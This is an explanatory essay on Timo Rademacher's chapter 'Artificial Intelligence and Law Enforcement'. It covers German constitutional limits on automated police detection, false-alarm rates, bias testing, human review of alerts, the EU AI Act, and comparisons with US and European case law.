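# Timo Rademacher's "Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement": the argument and the debate around it

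## What the chapter argues and the law it starts from

"Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement" is a book chapter by the German legal scholar Timo Rademacher about whether the state should let software look for suspicious behaviour, and under what conditions. It appears on pages 225–254 of Wischmeyer and Rademacher's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a sixteen-chapter collection that Springer first released electronically in November 2019. Rademacher has a doctorate in law from Heidelberg and a master's degree from Oxford, and he was an assistant professor at the University of Hannover when the book came out. The German research foundation DFG now lists him as a professor there, holding the chair of public law and the law of new technologies.

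The second part of the volume, which includes this chapter, covers the state's use of AI to apply its rules to people, as well as rules for machines and the companies that build them, a frequent subject of writing on AI regulation. The editors name law enforcement and taxation as fields where the state already uses AI in this way. Because the state is the user, the relevant law is mostly the law that binds it: police statutes and, above them, the fundamental rights in the constitution.

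### Smart law enforcement and older tools

Police forces have always used technology. Binoculars and hidden microphones extend an officer's senses, and a card index or a database extends an officer's memory, but a human still decides whom to watch and what to look up. A wiretap records someone the police already suspect, and an ordinary surveillance camera sends pictures to a screen, where someone has to notice that something is wrong.

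Smart law enforcement is the use of AI that detects suspicious conduct by itself, without an officer having first picked out a suspect. Suspicion used to be the reason for starting a search, but here it is the result. The search has to cover everybody within reach, because nobody knows beforehand whose behaviour will trigger an alert. The line between old and new tools is not perfectly sharp. A number-plate reader looks only for stolen vehicles that officers have already listed, but it too checks every passing car.

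Three applications recur in the debate. Predictive policing uses patterns in past data to estimate where crimes will happen or who may commit them. Rademacher (2017), in *Predictive Policing im deutschen Polizeirecht* ("Predictive Policing in German Police Law"), gave the example of burglaries and assaults in particular neighbourhoods or by particular individuals. Intelligent video surveillance uses software that recognises faces, objects or kinds of behaviour in camera footage and alerts an officer. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *„Verfassungsrechtlich ist das nicht tragbar“* ("Constitutionally, this is untenable"), reported in August 2026 that the German state of Thuringia wants to search the live streams of its surveillance cameras for patterns of behaviour, for instance on the Anger, a square in Erfurt. The experts whose opinions Schwarzbeck collected consider the draft police law incompatible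 with the German constitution. The third application is the screening of air passenger data, in which authorities run travellers' booking records through a computer to find possible terrorists, including people who are not on any list.

### Interference, proportionality and danger

German lawyers first ask whether a new police tool amounts to an interference. An interference is a state act that touches a fundamental right and therefore needs a legal basis and a justification. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing. Arrests and tax audits are interferences, and most are lawful. But if a tool does interfere with a right, the police may not use it until parliament passes a statute that defines with some precision what they may do, and the statute must survive review by the courts.

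For the analysis of data that the police already hold, this starting question was open for a long time. In a 2023 judgment on automated data analysis, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the argument that the interference lay in collecting the data and that reading them faster added nothing. According to Bergemann and Kinz (2026) in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* ("The Analysis Forgets Nothing"), it has been settled since then that such an analysis is a serious interference of its own, on top of the original collection.

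The right at stake is usually the right to informational self-determination, the German constitutional right to decide, in principle, how one's personal data are disclosed and used. The constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, does not mention it. The Constitutional Court derived it in a 1983 case about a national census from the general right of personality and the guarantee of human dignity. In *A Pantomime of Privacy*, the legal scholar Miller describes this as typical: the Basic Law contains explicit privacy protections that the United States Constitution lacks, and the Court has added to them by reading more general rights, such as dignity, expansively. The right holds only "in principle" because nobody owns their data in the sense of being able to veto every use, and parliament may restrict the right if it has good enough reasons.

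Whether the reasons are good enough depends on a four-step proportionality test. The planned cameras in Erfurt can illustrate it.

1. The interference must pursue a legitimate aim. Preventing assaults on a busy square is one.
2. It must be suitable, meaning that it does something for the aim. Here the quality of the software becomes a legal matter, because a program that cannot tell a brawl from an embrace contributes very little.
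3. It must be necessary: no milder means may exist that would work equally well. A critic would point to more officers on the beat. A supporter could reply that a program which discards the pictures of harmless passers-by intrudes less than an officer who watches all of them.
4. It must not cost more than it gains. The court weighs the benefit against the burden on everyone affected, including those who merely crossed the square.

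The last step involves judgment, so careful lawyers can reach different conclusions on the same facts. Failing it can also invalidate a law. The German statute on storing telephone and internet connection data was struck down in March 2010 because, as *Pitting Karlsruhe Against Luxembourg* explains, it met the standards of neither certainty nor proportionality. Legislators can improve a law's chances by making the interference lighter, and Bergemann and Kinz mainly point to the choice of databases that an analysis may use.

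German law separates prosecuting offences already committed from protecting the public against threats, a distinction that the English phrase "law enforcement" tends to hide. Different statutes govern the two. For example, according to German Law Archive's *BVerfGE 141, 220* (2024), an English summary of a Constitutional Court ruling, the Federal Criminal Police Office had law enforcement duties until the federal legislature in 2009 also gave it the task of protecting the public against international terrorism, which had previously belonged to the states. Tools that predict crimes fall under threat protection, since there may be no offence to prosecute at the time of the alert.

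Within threat protection, police law distinguishes between measures that investigate a possible danger and measures that end one. Officers who do not yet know whether a danger exists may ask questions or look more closely at a bag. Ordering a person to leave or keeping a passenger off a plane treats the danger as established and imposes the consequences on somebody. Rademacher based his 2017 answer on this distinction. He concluded that a match between a person and a statistical pattern may prompt further investigation by human officers but cannot by itself justify a final decision to that person's disadvantage. Police may therefore question an air traveller whose booking fits a suspicious pattern, but if the questions turn up nothing, the pattern alone gives them no ground to stop the journey.

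### The position

The 2020 chapter starts from the bolder premise that technology already detects suspicious activities "better than human police officers ever could". Brigante (2021), reviewing the volume in the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*, quoted this claim from the chapter's first page. It is hard to dispute for money laundering, since no police force could read every bank transfer in a country. It is much less obvious for a crowded square, where an officer with some local knowledge may understand at once why two people are shouting at each other.

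From this premise, Rademacher argues that legislators and law enforcement agencies should consider using AI technologies that work well enough, where "enough" depends on the field of application. Supporters of surveillance usually have to explain why the police need another instrument. On Rademacher's view, a parliament can still reject an instrument that demonstrably works, but it also owes an explanation, because the alternative is to keep relying on people who detect less.

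This argument is stronger than it may look, because current policing has flaws of its own. Daimler und Benz Stiftung's *Brauchen wir ein „Recht“ auf Rechtsverstoß?* (2020) ("Do We Need a 'Right' to Break the Law?"), a foundation's press release about Rademacher's research, points out that the state mostly carries out spot checks, so who gets caught is more or less a matter of chance. Human officers also get tired, and some stop people because of how they look. A fair assessment would compare a machine's errors with those of the officers a country actually has, and would count the victims of offences those officers miss, because a machine compared with an ideal officer will always be rejected.

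Better detection does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Brigante reports that Rademacher also considers how far AI falls short of humans in balancing interests. An officer who sees a man climbing through a ground-floor window can find out that he has locked himself out, and can let a trivial breach go. A program that raises an alert has not checked for an innocent explanation or weighed whether the breach is worth pursuing. This limitation, combined with the rule from 2017 that only humans may take the final step against a person, suggests using machines to detect possible breaches and making officials responsible for what happens next.

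Concern about discrimination likewise limits the use of these tools but can also support it. In 2017, Rademacher made their use conditional on the authorities being able to rule out an unqualified reliance on criteria such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The police may be able to test a program for such criteria and remove them, which is difficult to do with an officer's habits. If so, a well-built tool might make policing less discriminatory than it is now. Whether such tools exist is an empirical question.

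The chapter examines German, European and American judgments on whether the constitution would allow a legislator to follow the recommendation. In 2020 these judgments were confusing when read together. *Regulating Governmental Data Mining* describes how US Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s left the computerised screening of personal records largely free of constitutional limits, while the German Constitutional Court in 2006 imposed strict requirements on any preventive use of it.

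A complaint that the courts offer too little guidance would carry less weight in Germany today than it did in 2020, when the chapter appeared, at least for the analysis of police databases. Bergemann and Kinz find it remarkable how fully the 2023 judgment sets out what legislators can do to control the intensity of a data analysis, and they cannot understand why legislators have made so little use of this. The federation and the states have nonetheless responded to the judgment with a great variety of provisions, as Bäuerle (2026) observes in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* ("New Game, New Luck"). Constitutional complaints against two of these provisions were already pending in September 2026.

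The chapter's last claim concerns perfect enforcement, in which the state detects or prevents every breach of the law. The state could approach this if the technology works and the courts permit it. Rademacher does not treat this as an obvious gain. He writes that the availability of such technology forces a decision on whether, where and when society might wish to preserve "the freedom to disobey the rule(s) of law" (p. 250). Until now nobody had to make that decision, because the police could never catch everyone.

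### From predictive policing to a right to break the law

Rademacher's earlier and later writing makes this claim easier to understand. The 2017 article is mainly about what the police may do under German law. The Constitutional Court's case law in effect forbids dragnet searches, in which many people's records are automatically compared with a profile to find suspects. Rademacher argued that this case law still allows predictive policing if the patterns used are specific, reliable and free of discrimination. He added that there are good reasons to oppose comprehensive surveillance even if it is almost perfect, a reservation that those conditions do not explain. He developed criteria to stop a slide towards such surveillance and applied them to the then new German statute on air passenger data, with mixed results.

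The chapter broadens the scope to three legal systems and to automated detection in general. It also moves from what the police may do to what legislators ought to consider. This makes the old reservation more pressing, because someone who recommends tools because they work well has to explain why they could ever be used too much. If a tool is accurate and fair, the familiar complaints about wrong suspicion are much weaker, so the objection needs another reason, and Rademacher proposes the freedom to disobey.

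Rademacher pursued it further in 2020, in an article on a right to violate the law and in a research project that the Daimler and Benz Foundation supported with 40,000 euros over two years. The project goes beyond detection to impossibility structures, technical arrangements that make breaking a rule impossible instead of punishing it afterwards, such as a car that will not start for a drunk driver. Rademacher told the foundation that nobody could have imagined full enforcement when legislators drafted the existing laws, and that many of these laws are stricter than a functioning community needs. The chapter thus marks a turning point in his work, because it both recommends the technology and looks for a limit to it.

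Readers can accept parts of this position and reject others. Much depends on whether automated detection is accurate, fair and accountable enough to recommend. That involves both error rates and who is responsible for mistakes. A tool that meets this standard might still violate fundamental rights because it scans everyone to find a few offenders. Even if it violates no rights, readers may still disagree about whether people should stay free to break some laws.

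## Whether automated detection is accurate, fair and accountable enough

Rademacher recommends only technology that works well enough, but this leaves open how well it must work. His 2017 rule that a pattern match may only start an inquiry gives part of the answer, because the more specific and reliable the pattern is, the further the police may take that inquiry, provided they can rule out an "unqualified" reliance on traits such as race or religion.

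Suppose officers are looking for drug couriers among air passengers. The pattern "travels alone and paid in cash" fits thousands of people. "Booked the day before departure, through an agency known from four earlier cases, with a return flight after 36 hours" fits very few, so it is specific. It is reliable only if people who fit it have often turned out to be couriers. A weak pattern might justify rereading the booking, and a strong one might justify questioning the passenger at the gate. The word "unqualified" seems to leave room for a trait that comes from the facts of a case, such as a witness's description of a suspect, but it excludes treating the trait as a general sign of danger.

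### How many alerts are right

Even very good software produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people in a day, 10 of whom are offenders. The software catches 99% of offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will correctly flag about 10 offenders and wrongly flag about 100 harmless people (0.1% of 99,990). So only about 9% of the alerts are right, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise the software as 99.9% accurate.

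This is because offenders are so rare. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were offenders, the same software would raise 990 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so 91% of the alerts would be correct. An error rate therefore means little unless we know whom the police are scanning and for what.

A 9% chance that a person flagged by the software is an offender is a good reason to look more closely, but a very bad reason to arrest them. An officer checking bags at random would need some 10,000 checks to find one offender, compared with about 11 when checking only people the software has flagged. Rademacher's rule lets the police benefit from this improvement without treating the other ten people as culprits.

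Even a short question takes a minute of those ten people's time. A bag search in front of colleagues or a missed connection is a much greater burden, and the burden grows if the police keep a record of the alert. The rule limits what can happen to each person, but not how many people are affected. At 100 false alarms a day, one station would produce 36,500 a year. If each inquiry takes fifteen minutes, 110 alerts also use more than 27 hours of officers' time every day.

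### What police trials have found

Precobs, a German program, predicts where burglaries are likely, not who will commit them. It relies on the observation that professional burglars often strike again nearby within days. If the method of entry and the stolen goods suggest a professional, the program flags the area within about 250 metres for up to a week. It issues no alert if a smashed window pane suggests an amateur. An officer reviews the forecast before patrols go out. According to AI Justice Atlas' *Germany* (2026), a survey of AI in the German justice system, police first deployed Precobs in 2014 and later dropped it in major cities because it had too few data points to stay statistically reliable.

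It is unclear whether the software ever prevented many burglaries. The Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated a pilot in the state of Baden-Württemberg and found moderate effects at best, which it had difficulty attributing to the software. This is partly because, when a patrol drives through a marked area and nobody breaks in, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have scared the burglar off. North Rhine-Westphalia has nonetheless gone much further with a similar tool, SKALA. The state piloted it in six cities from 2015, and AI Justice Atlas reports that it covered almost the whole state by June 2026.

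The best-known German figures on face recognition come from a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. Members of the federal parliament quoted them in a question to the government, archived by kleineAnfragen as *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* ("Results of the Pilot Project on Biometric Face Recognition at Berlin Südkreuz Station"). In the first phase, the systems had to find 312 test participants, whose photographs were in the database, among the people passing the cameras. According to the official report, the combined system had a hit rate of 76.7% and a false-hit rate of 0.67%, and two of the three manufacturers' products were fit for police use. The members of parliament doubted the trial's set-up and statistics.

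Taken at face value and applied to the 100,000 people in the example above, the Südkreuz rates give a sobering result.

| Software and crowd | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 10 offenders | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Same software, 1,000 offenders | 990 | 99 | 91% |
| A tenth of the false alarms, 10 offenders | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Südkreuz rates, 10 wanted people | 8 | 670 | 1% |

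These figures are about eight years old, too old to judge the software of 2026 by. The pilot never became a permanent programme. However, Frankfurt's police have used AI video surveillance around the city's main station since July 2025 to find missing persons and terrorism suspects. According to Euro Security's trade-press report *AI-supported video analysis*, the police may search for a person only after a court order. Such a system looks for people whom officers have already named, so it is less legally novel than software that identifies new suspects.

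Mannheim has the German system closest to what Rademacher had in mind. Since December 2018, software there has searched camera footage for behaviour such as hitting, running or falling, without recognising faces. It reports a possible assault to the police control room, where officers look at the live pictures and decide what to do. The state government told the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, the state parliament, that the project was going well but that the software was not yet ready for the market. In a further answer to the Landtag, it said that a three-year extension to the end of 2026 was meant to make the software market-ready. A conclusive evaluation is due only in early 2027, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Police*, a news report, so the system will have run in a public square for about eight years without one.

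Berlin changed its police law in 2025 to allow behaviour detection without first establishing that the technology was suitable. The Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll* (2026), the transcript of a committee hearing in June, records plans to start at two crime hotspots, Kottbusser Tor and Warschauer Brücke. The city's interior senator said the pilot was meant to find out whether the technology is suitable at all. A member of the governing coalition was more confident, having watched a demonstration in Stuttgart in which a man ran through a crowd with a machete and officers already on the square disarmed him within 60 seconds. But a staged machete attack is about as easy a case as the software will get, and a shove between friends is both much harder to assess and far more common.

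Passenger-data screening is the hardest case numerically. If one traveller in a million is a terrorist, software as accurate as the imaginary camera software in the worked example would flag about 1,000 innocent travellers for each terrorist it found. At the other end of the scale, AI Justice Atlas describes software for child abuse investigations that, in tests, correctly sorted 92% of images as illegal or permitted. It is less accurate than the camera software but very useful, because investigators apply it to material seized from suspects and check the results themselves.

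### Whether software can make policing less discriminatory

The hope that automated detection can be fair rests on being able to test a program for bias more directly than an officer's hunch. Testers can more or less isolate the effect of a feature such as skin colour by running the program on the same scenes again, changing only that feature, and counting how the alerts change. Nobody can rerun an officer's decision to stop a young man in this way. If testers find a bias in the program, they can correct it for every camera at once.

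A bias in a program also reaches every camera that runs it at once, whereas a prejudiced officer does harm on only one beat. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (2021), a study of automation in policing, calls the human kind "retail bias" and the algorithmic kind "wholesale bias", and treats replacing the first with the second as a fundamental change in the kind of discrimination that is possible. People also tend to think technical results are more objective than they are.

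Much of the skew can come from police records, which reflect where officers looked as well as where offences happened. If patrols concentrate on one district, they will record more offences there, and a program trained on those records will send even more patrols there. The severity of the skew depends on the offence. Victims usually report burglaries themselves, so burglary records reflect more than where officers looked. Police mostly record drug possession when they search somebody, so a program forecasting drug offences would largely predict where officers search.

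Deleting race or nationality from the data doesn't solve this, because other variables carry the same information. SKALA uses hundreds of factors, from the distance to the nearest motorway exit to the socioeconomic make-up of a neighbourhood, which in many cities is a good indicator of where residents' families come from. This does not prove that SKALA discriminates, since poorer areas may really have more break-ins and a passing patrol doesn't accuse anyone. But only comparing its errors across groups could show whether it does, and that requires the information the designers removed. To learn whether a program flags Muslims more often, testers must know who in the test data is Muslim, and German authorities have good reasons not to keep lists of Muslims.

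An average error rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose that a minority of 10,000 people in the worked example receives half of the 100 false alarms. Its members then face a 0.5% risk of a false alarm, nine times that of everyone else, while the overall rate is still only 0.1%.

Behaviour detection offers the best prospect of improvement. In AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance*, Markus Müller of the Fraunhofer Society, the research organisation that develops the Mannheim software, describes his vision of police seeing people in public spaces as stick figures. Stick figures have no skin colour, and a punch looks much the same whoever throws it. But the advantage depends on what counts as suspicious. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses (4. Ausschuss)* (2026), a July committee recommendation for a new Federal Police Act, would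 let software look for signs of an offence in how people move and where they stay. A program that flags people for hanging around will mostly flag homeless people and teenagers, even if it detects no protected traits.

The argument for less discriminatory policing is sound but limited, because it describes what testing could achieve, and someone still has to do the testing. The committee's text provides for a scientific evaluation of a system's effectiveness and its impact on fundamental rights, starting two years after the system goes into operation. It does not list error rates by group among the things to evaluate.

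### Whether human review is a real check

German legislators have largely adopted the idea that an alert may do no more than start an inquiry. Berlin's police law rules out official measures triggered by automated analysis alone. Under the federal proposal, officers would have to check at once whether a detected pattern indicates a danger, and the software could follow the person from camera to camera only if it does. The Deutscher Bundestag text is stricter on live face recognition, where two officers trained in the risks of AI would have to check each proposed match separately, or one officer in an emergency. The police would also have to record the number of false matches. This last duty would apply only to face recognition, although it is needed at least as much for behaviour detection, where nobody has named a suspect beforehand.

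An officer who confirmed every alert without looking would formally satisfy the Berlin rule. A review is real only if the officer has information that the program lacked or makes a judgment that it could not. In Mannheim the officer sees the scene and can often tell a fight from horseplay within seconds. An officer who receives a passenger's booking because it fits a pattern sees mainly the data that the computer has already used, and must look elsewhere or talk to the traveller to learn anything new.

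Police forces could measure whether the check works by counting how many alerts reviewers reject. In the worked example, careful reviewers would reject about ten alerts in eleven. If they rejected almost none, they would be trusting the machine far too much. Reviewers are also likely to make the opposite mistake, since someone who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may dismiss the eleventh alert even if it is correct.

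Interviews with German police suggest that competent reviewers are hard to find. Brandner and Louban (2024), in *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, drew on two research projects, one on forged identities in video and one on data analysis in organised crime cases. Investigators often did not know enough about how the systems work, and data analysts did not always know enough about the case to interpret a result. The two groups needed long exchanges to produce useful results. It often appeared unclear who was responsible, and the handling of errors needed improvement. The interviews concerned investigations, where there is time for a second opinion, whereas control room staff responding to a live alert have very little.

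Courts later face the same problem. heise's *Data analysis and criminal prosecution* reports that Christoph Krehl, a former judge at the Federal Court of Justice, thinks judges must be able to understand and explain how such systems work. bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court* explains that the Constitutional Court considers a data analysis a more serious interference when it uses AI, partly because the results are hard to trace. If an officer cannot say why the software flagged someone, that person can hardly contest the suspicion, and it becomes unclear whether the manufacturer, the analyst or the officer is responsible. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* calls this a "responsibility vacuum" and insists that organisations must not allow one.

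Legislators can address part of the problem through how they write the statute. In *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement*, Kolain (2025) recounts the dispute over a 2024 German security package meant to let authorities search the internet for faces. The federal data protection commissioner objected that the draft did not even sketch how the technology would work, and so contained no specific safeguards. Kolain proposes that police, developers and supervisory authorities, possibly joined by legislators, test such systems together in a controlled setting before parliament settles the final wording. Berlin and the federal committee have instead chosen to grant the power first and evaluate it afterwards.

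### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sorts systems by risk, banning some uses and attaching duties to others. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* calls it a turning point after years in which institutions issued large numbers of ethical standards for AI. Three of the Act's rules matter most for policing.

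Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited using AI to predict that a person will commit an offence if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. This ban is stricter than Rademacher's rule, because it excludes such a prediction even as a reason to start an inquiry. But the word "solely" narrows the ban, and the Act exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban also does not cover forecasts about places, so it does not apply to Precobs or SKALA.

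The police are also generally forbidden to use live face recognition in public spaces. They may use it only to search for victims of abduction or trafficking and for missing persons, to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. They need a national law and the approval of a court or an independent authority. They may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. Rademacher had drawn a very similar conclusion from German police law in 2017. The proposed federal provision stays within these limits and is stricter in places. It does not cover searches for suspects in past crimes, and a court order would need renewal after at most 72 hours.

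The third rule is the duty of human oversight for high-risk systems. Manufacturers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, disregard their output and stop them. For face recognition and similar identification systems, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match, though national or EU law may exempt the police where this requirement would be disproportionate. Kolain lists lie detectors and software that assesses people's personality or past criminal behaviour among the high-risk police uses. These uses are still unlawful without a proportionate basis in national law.

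The oversight duty does not apply until 2 December 2027, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the obligations for the listed high-risk uses, including those in policing. Even then, it may not cover the cameras in Mannheim, because software that detects a punch but identifies nobody and builds no profile does not clearly fit any of the high-risk categories for law enforcement. EU data protection law already requires meaningful human control over automated decisions, but a control-room alert is arguably not yet a decision. People on a square who set off a false alarm are therefore protected mainly by German police law and by how carefully an officer looks at the screen.

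## Whether scanning everyone violates fundamental rights

A person who crosses a monitored square without triggering an alert isn't questioned or delayed, and probably never learns they were scanned. If the scan itself interferes with a right, the police have to justify scanning the whole crowd. Otherwise, they only have to justify what they do after an alert. Rademacher and the German Constitutional Court weigh such scans very differently.

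### Why a scan that finds nothing still counts

The German case law begins with a search for terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Police in North Rhine-Westphalia obtained about five million records from universities, residents' registers and the central register of foreigners. They filtered the records for male students and former students aged 18 to 40 who were Muslim or came from certain mostly Muslim countries. This left about 11,000 records, and the search apparently exposed no terrorists. In April 2006 the Constitutional Court found the search unconstitutional. According to the International Commission of Jurists' summary, the police may trawl databases like this only when there is a concrete threat to people's lives or liberty, or to the existence of the federation or a state, and a general fear of another attack is not enough.

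The judges stressed the search's wide scatter range (*Streubreite*), meaning it affected many people who had given no cause for it. They found that it interfered with the rights of everyone whose data the police had deliberately gathered for the comparison. The only exception was data that computers pick up for purely technical reasons and discard at once, anonymously and without a trace.

Two years later the Federal Constitutional Court extended this exception in *Automatisierte Erfassung von Kraftfahrzeugkennzeichen* (2008) ("Automatic Recording of Vehicle Number Plates"). Cameras in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein read the number plates of passing cars and compared them with police lists. The Court held that the right protected drivers only if their plates matched a list, so those whose plates the system immediately deleted had suffered no interference. Yet it also ruled that the police may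 not record plates without cause or across the whole territory. The two positions are difficult to reconcile, because if unmatched drivers suffer no interference, it is hard to see whom a camera on every road would harm.

In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), the Federal Constitutional Court abandoned its earlier view and held that a plate check interferes with a driver's rights even when it finds no match. A man with homes in Bavaria and Austria, who often drove on Bavarian motorways, had brought the case. The system can find a wanted car only by checking all the others, so the police have an interest in checking every plate. Drivers may continue unhindered only if they are not on the list. Similarly, if officers stopped every pedestrian for a second to glance at their papers, few people would say that the officers had stopped only those they arrested.

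The Federal Constitutional Court found that the interference was of considerable weight. Number plates are public and identify a person only indirectly, the comparison takes seconds, and the system deletes unmatched plates before anyone sees them, all of which makes the interference less serious. But the cameras work covertly, scan countless people who gave the police no reason to check them, and can make people feel watched. The police must normally have a specific reason for the check and must be protecting something of at least equal weight.

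These concerns are stronger for cameras that detect suspicious behaviour, because they film bodies and faces instead of licence plates. People who don't know that software has assessed them cannot go to court over it, so unlawful scanning may continue for years. The risk of abuse also grows as monitoring expands, since an official who wants to follow a political opponent through a fully monitored city needs only a new search term. Monitoring may also have what lawyers call a chilling effect, where people who feel watched give up lawful activities such as going to a demonstration or a mosque.

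The Court nevertheless let most of the Bavarian powers stand. Miller sees this as part of a pattern in Germany, where intrusive powers usually survive review once legislators add detailed safeguards. He doubts that precise deletion deadlines amount to a right to be left alone. Some of the Court's judges have objected for a different reason, complaining in their dissents in a 2016 case on the Federal Criminal Police Office that their colleagues were too deeply involved in security policy.

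### From chilling effects to proving one's innocence

Rademacher noticed a change of argument in paragraph 51 of the 2018 decision. In earlier rulings, the Court had argued that surveillance discourages people from using their freedoms. Here, as he read it, the Court no longer mentioned this chilling effect and instead claimed that members of a free community do not have to account constantly for their own righteousness. He doubted that the judges meant to depart from the earlier rulings, since they cited them in support.

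The Court's official English translation supports Rademacher only in part. People must be able to move "without having to prove their integrity as law-abiding citizens", but also "without the feeling of constantly being under surveillance". The passage therefore still refers to the feeling of surveillance, but it does not claim that this feeling makes people change their behaviour.

That omission matters, because a claim about behaviour needs evidence. If studies showed that nobody avoids a monitored square, the chilling-effect argument would fail there. Such studies would not refute the claim about proving one's integrity, which concerns how a state should treat people who have done nothing. Better software would not refute it either, because even a perfectly accurate scanner makes everybody pass a test. The claim does need limits, since few people object to airline passengers having their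 bags scanned. The Court accepts checks without specific grounds where people engage in risky activities.

### How American and European judges differ

The US Supreme Court has been more concerned about long observation of one person than about brief checks of many. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had followed a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS tracker. The majority ruled against them because they had physically attached the device to the car. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, would have relied on the length of the tracking instead. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority took up that reasoning. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, and the Court held that the government generally needs a warrant based on probable cause to get such records.

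The judges in *Carpenter* noted that phone companies log everyone's movements, not just those of suspects, but they said their ruling did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras. So a camera system that flags a punch and deletes the data on everyone else would probably face few constitutional obstacles in the United States, whereas in Germany its operators would have to justify the scan itself.

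An older line of American cases comes even closer to Rademacher's thinking. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff of a lawfully stopped car is not a search, because it reveals only contraband, in which nobody has a legitimate privacy interest. By that logic, a program that reveals only crimes would invade nobody's privacy. Justice Souter dissented because dogs make mistakes, and a false alert leads officers to open innocent people's bags.

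The European Court of Justice has been closer to the German judges. In 2014 it annulled an EU directive that required telecommunications companies to store practically everyone's connection data, and in 2022 it found that German storage rules also violated EU law. Schmid (2023) describes both rulings in *Weltrecht^2 Backbone Documents*. The court still allows general storage for a limited period when a country faces a serious threat to its national security.

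In June 2022 the same court upheld the directive on air passenger data, although it described the screening as continuous, untargeted and systematic. Authorities may screen everyone on flights between the EU and other countries. On flights within the EU, they may screen everyone only if there is a genuine terrorist threat, and must otherwise select particular routes. The court was probably more lenient partly because a booking covers one journey, while connection data can reveal most of a person's daily life. European law therefore permits some scanning of people who have given no cause for suspicion, if legislators limit it to a particular place and purpose.

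### What greater accuracy changes

Rademacher thinks that several of the courts' arguments weaken as detection becomes more specific and reliable, because officers see fewer innocent people. An officer watching monitors sees who is kissing whom and who enters an addiction clinic, whereas the software in the earlier example would show officers only 110 of 100,000 passers-by.

The claim that "this is no one's business" then weakens, since no person learns the private fact. The scatter range also shrinks if one counts only the people an officer looks at. People who obey the law have less reason to change their behaviour if they know the software reacts only to breaches. Rademacher developed much of this argument in 2017 and returned to it in 2020, when he also noted that the evidence for chilling effects was rather weak.

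The argument works well against the crude objection that more technology always means less privacy, but it assumes an accuracy that current tools do not always deliver. In its passenger-data ruling, the European Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people flagged by automated screening were found to be false matches when their cases were individually reviewed. Officials doing these reviews had to look at the bookings of travellers who had done nothing wrong.

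The argument also depends on the operator deleting the data. If it is kept, a scan that reveals little today can reveal much more once someone has better software or a new purpose. ACLU's *Free Future*, the technology blog of an American civil liberties group, reports that Flock, a surveillance company known for its number-plate cameras, now uses AI to alert the police to people whose movement patterns it considers suspicious. Drivers who accepted the cameras as a way to find stolen cars did not necessarily accept having their movements analysed in this way.

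German law partly addresses the problem. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) requires a forecast, based on facts, that the stored data can help to prevent or prosecute crimes. Legislators must also set an appropriate retention period, because such a forecast usually becomes less convincing over time. Deleting data immediately would protect people better, but it only works for tools that don't need past data.

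Much of the remaining disagreement is about trust. Rademacher traces the chilling-effect argument to fears that individual officials will misuse their access and, at the extreme, that a government will become totalitarian. In his view, this diffuse mistrust has to remain abstract in a functioning democracy, and the courts have turned it into a substantive limit on what parliament may allow.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, illustrates the first fear with concrete cases in which prosecutors charged American officers with using location databases to stalk former partners. It adds that access logs record such abuse only after it has happened. Logs may deter some officers, but they don't protect a victim whose location an officer has already looked up.

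The second fear is that AI policing weakens checks on the executive and concentrates power in fewer hands. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* argues this about the United States and adds that these effects will become more significant as the technology improves. A government that needs thousands of officers to watch its opponents depends on their cooperation, and some may refuse or talk to journalists. Accurate software lets it use far fewer officers. This is the best reply to Rademacher, because it makes accuracy part of the danger rather than a safeguard. It does not show that every camera is unacceptable. A country with independent courts and a free press can reasonably take a risk that would be reckless elsewhere, though the equipment will still be available if those protections weaken.

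The evidence on chilling effects has improved. After the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, a researcher examined how people's use of Wikipedia changed. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* describes the result as clear and compelling evidence that the threat of surveillance deterred tens of millions of people, maybe more, from freely informing themselves online. This undermines any general claim that chilling effects are imaginary. However, reading about sensitive topics under secret service surveillance differs greatly from walking past a camera used to detect punches, and the study does not measure how many people avoid the square in Mannheim. It does suggest that people react to what they believe about surveillance, so accurate software will reassure them only if they know how it works and trust the operator.

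### Video that hides people until there is cause

Rademacher refers to a technical way of reducing this mistrust, "revocable anonymisation", which Feiten and colleagues proposed in 2016. Software finds the people in a video and encrypts that part of the picture, so an officer watching a station sees dark shapes moving through it. Whoever holds the key can restore the original image if there is cause, for instance after a robbery. If a judge holds the key, an officer cannot look up an acquaintance out of curiosity.

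The 2018 decision may also give the method a legal advantage. The judges distinguished number-plate readers from speed cameras, which measure every car but record personal data only when someone drives too fast, so only the speeding driver suffers an interference. If a behaviour detector worked on anonymous shapes and revealed a person only after an alert, its operators could argue that it resembles a speed camera.

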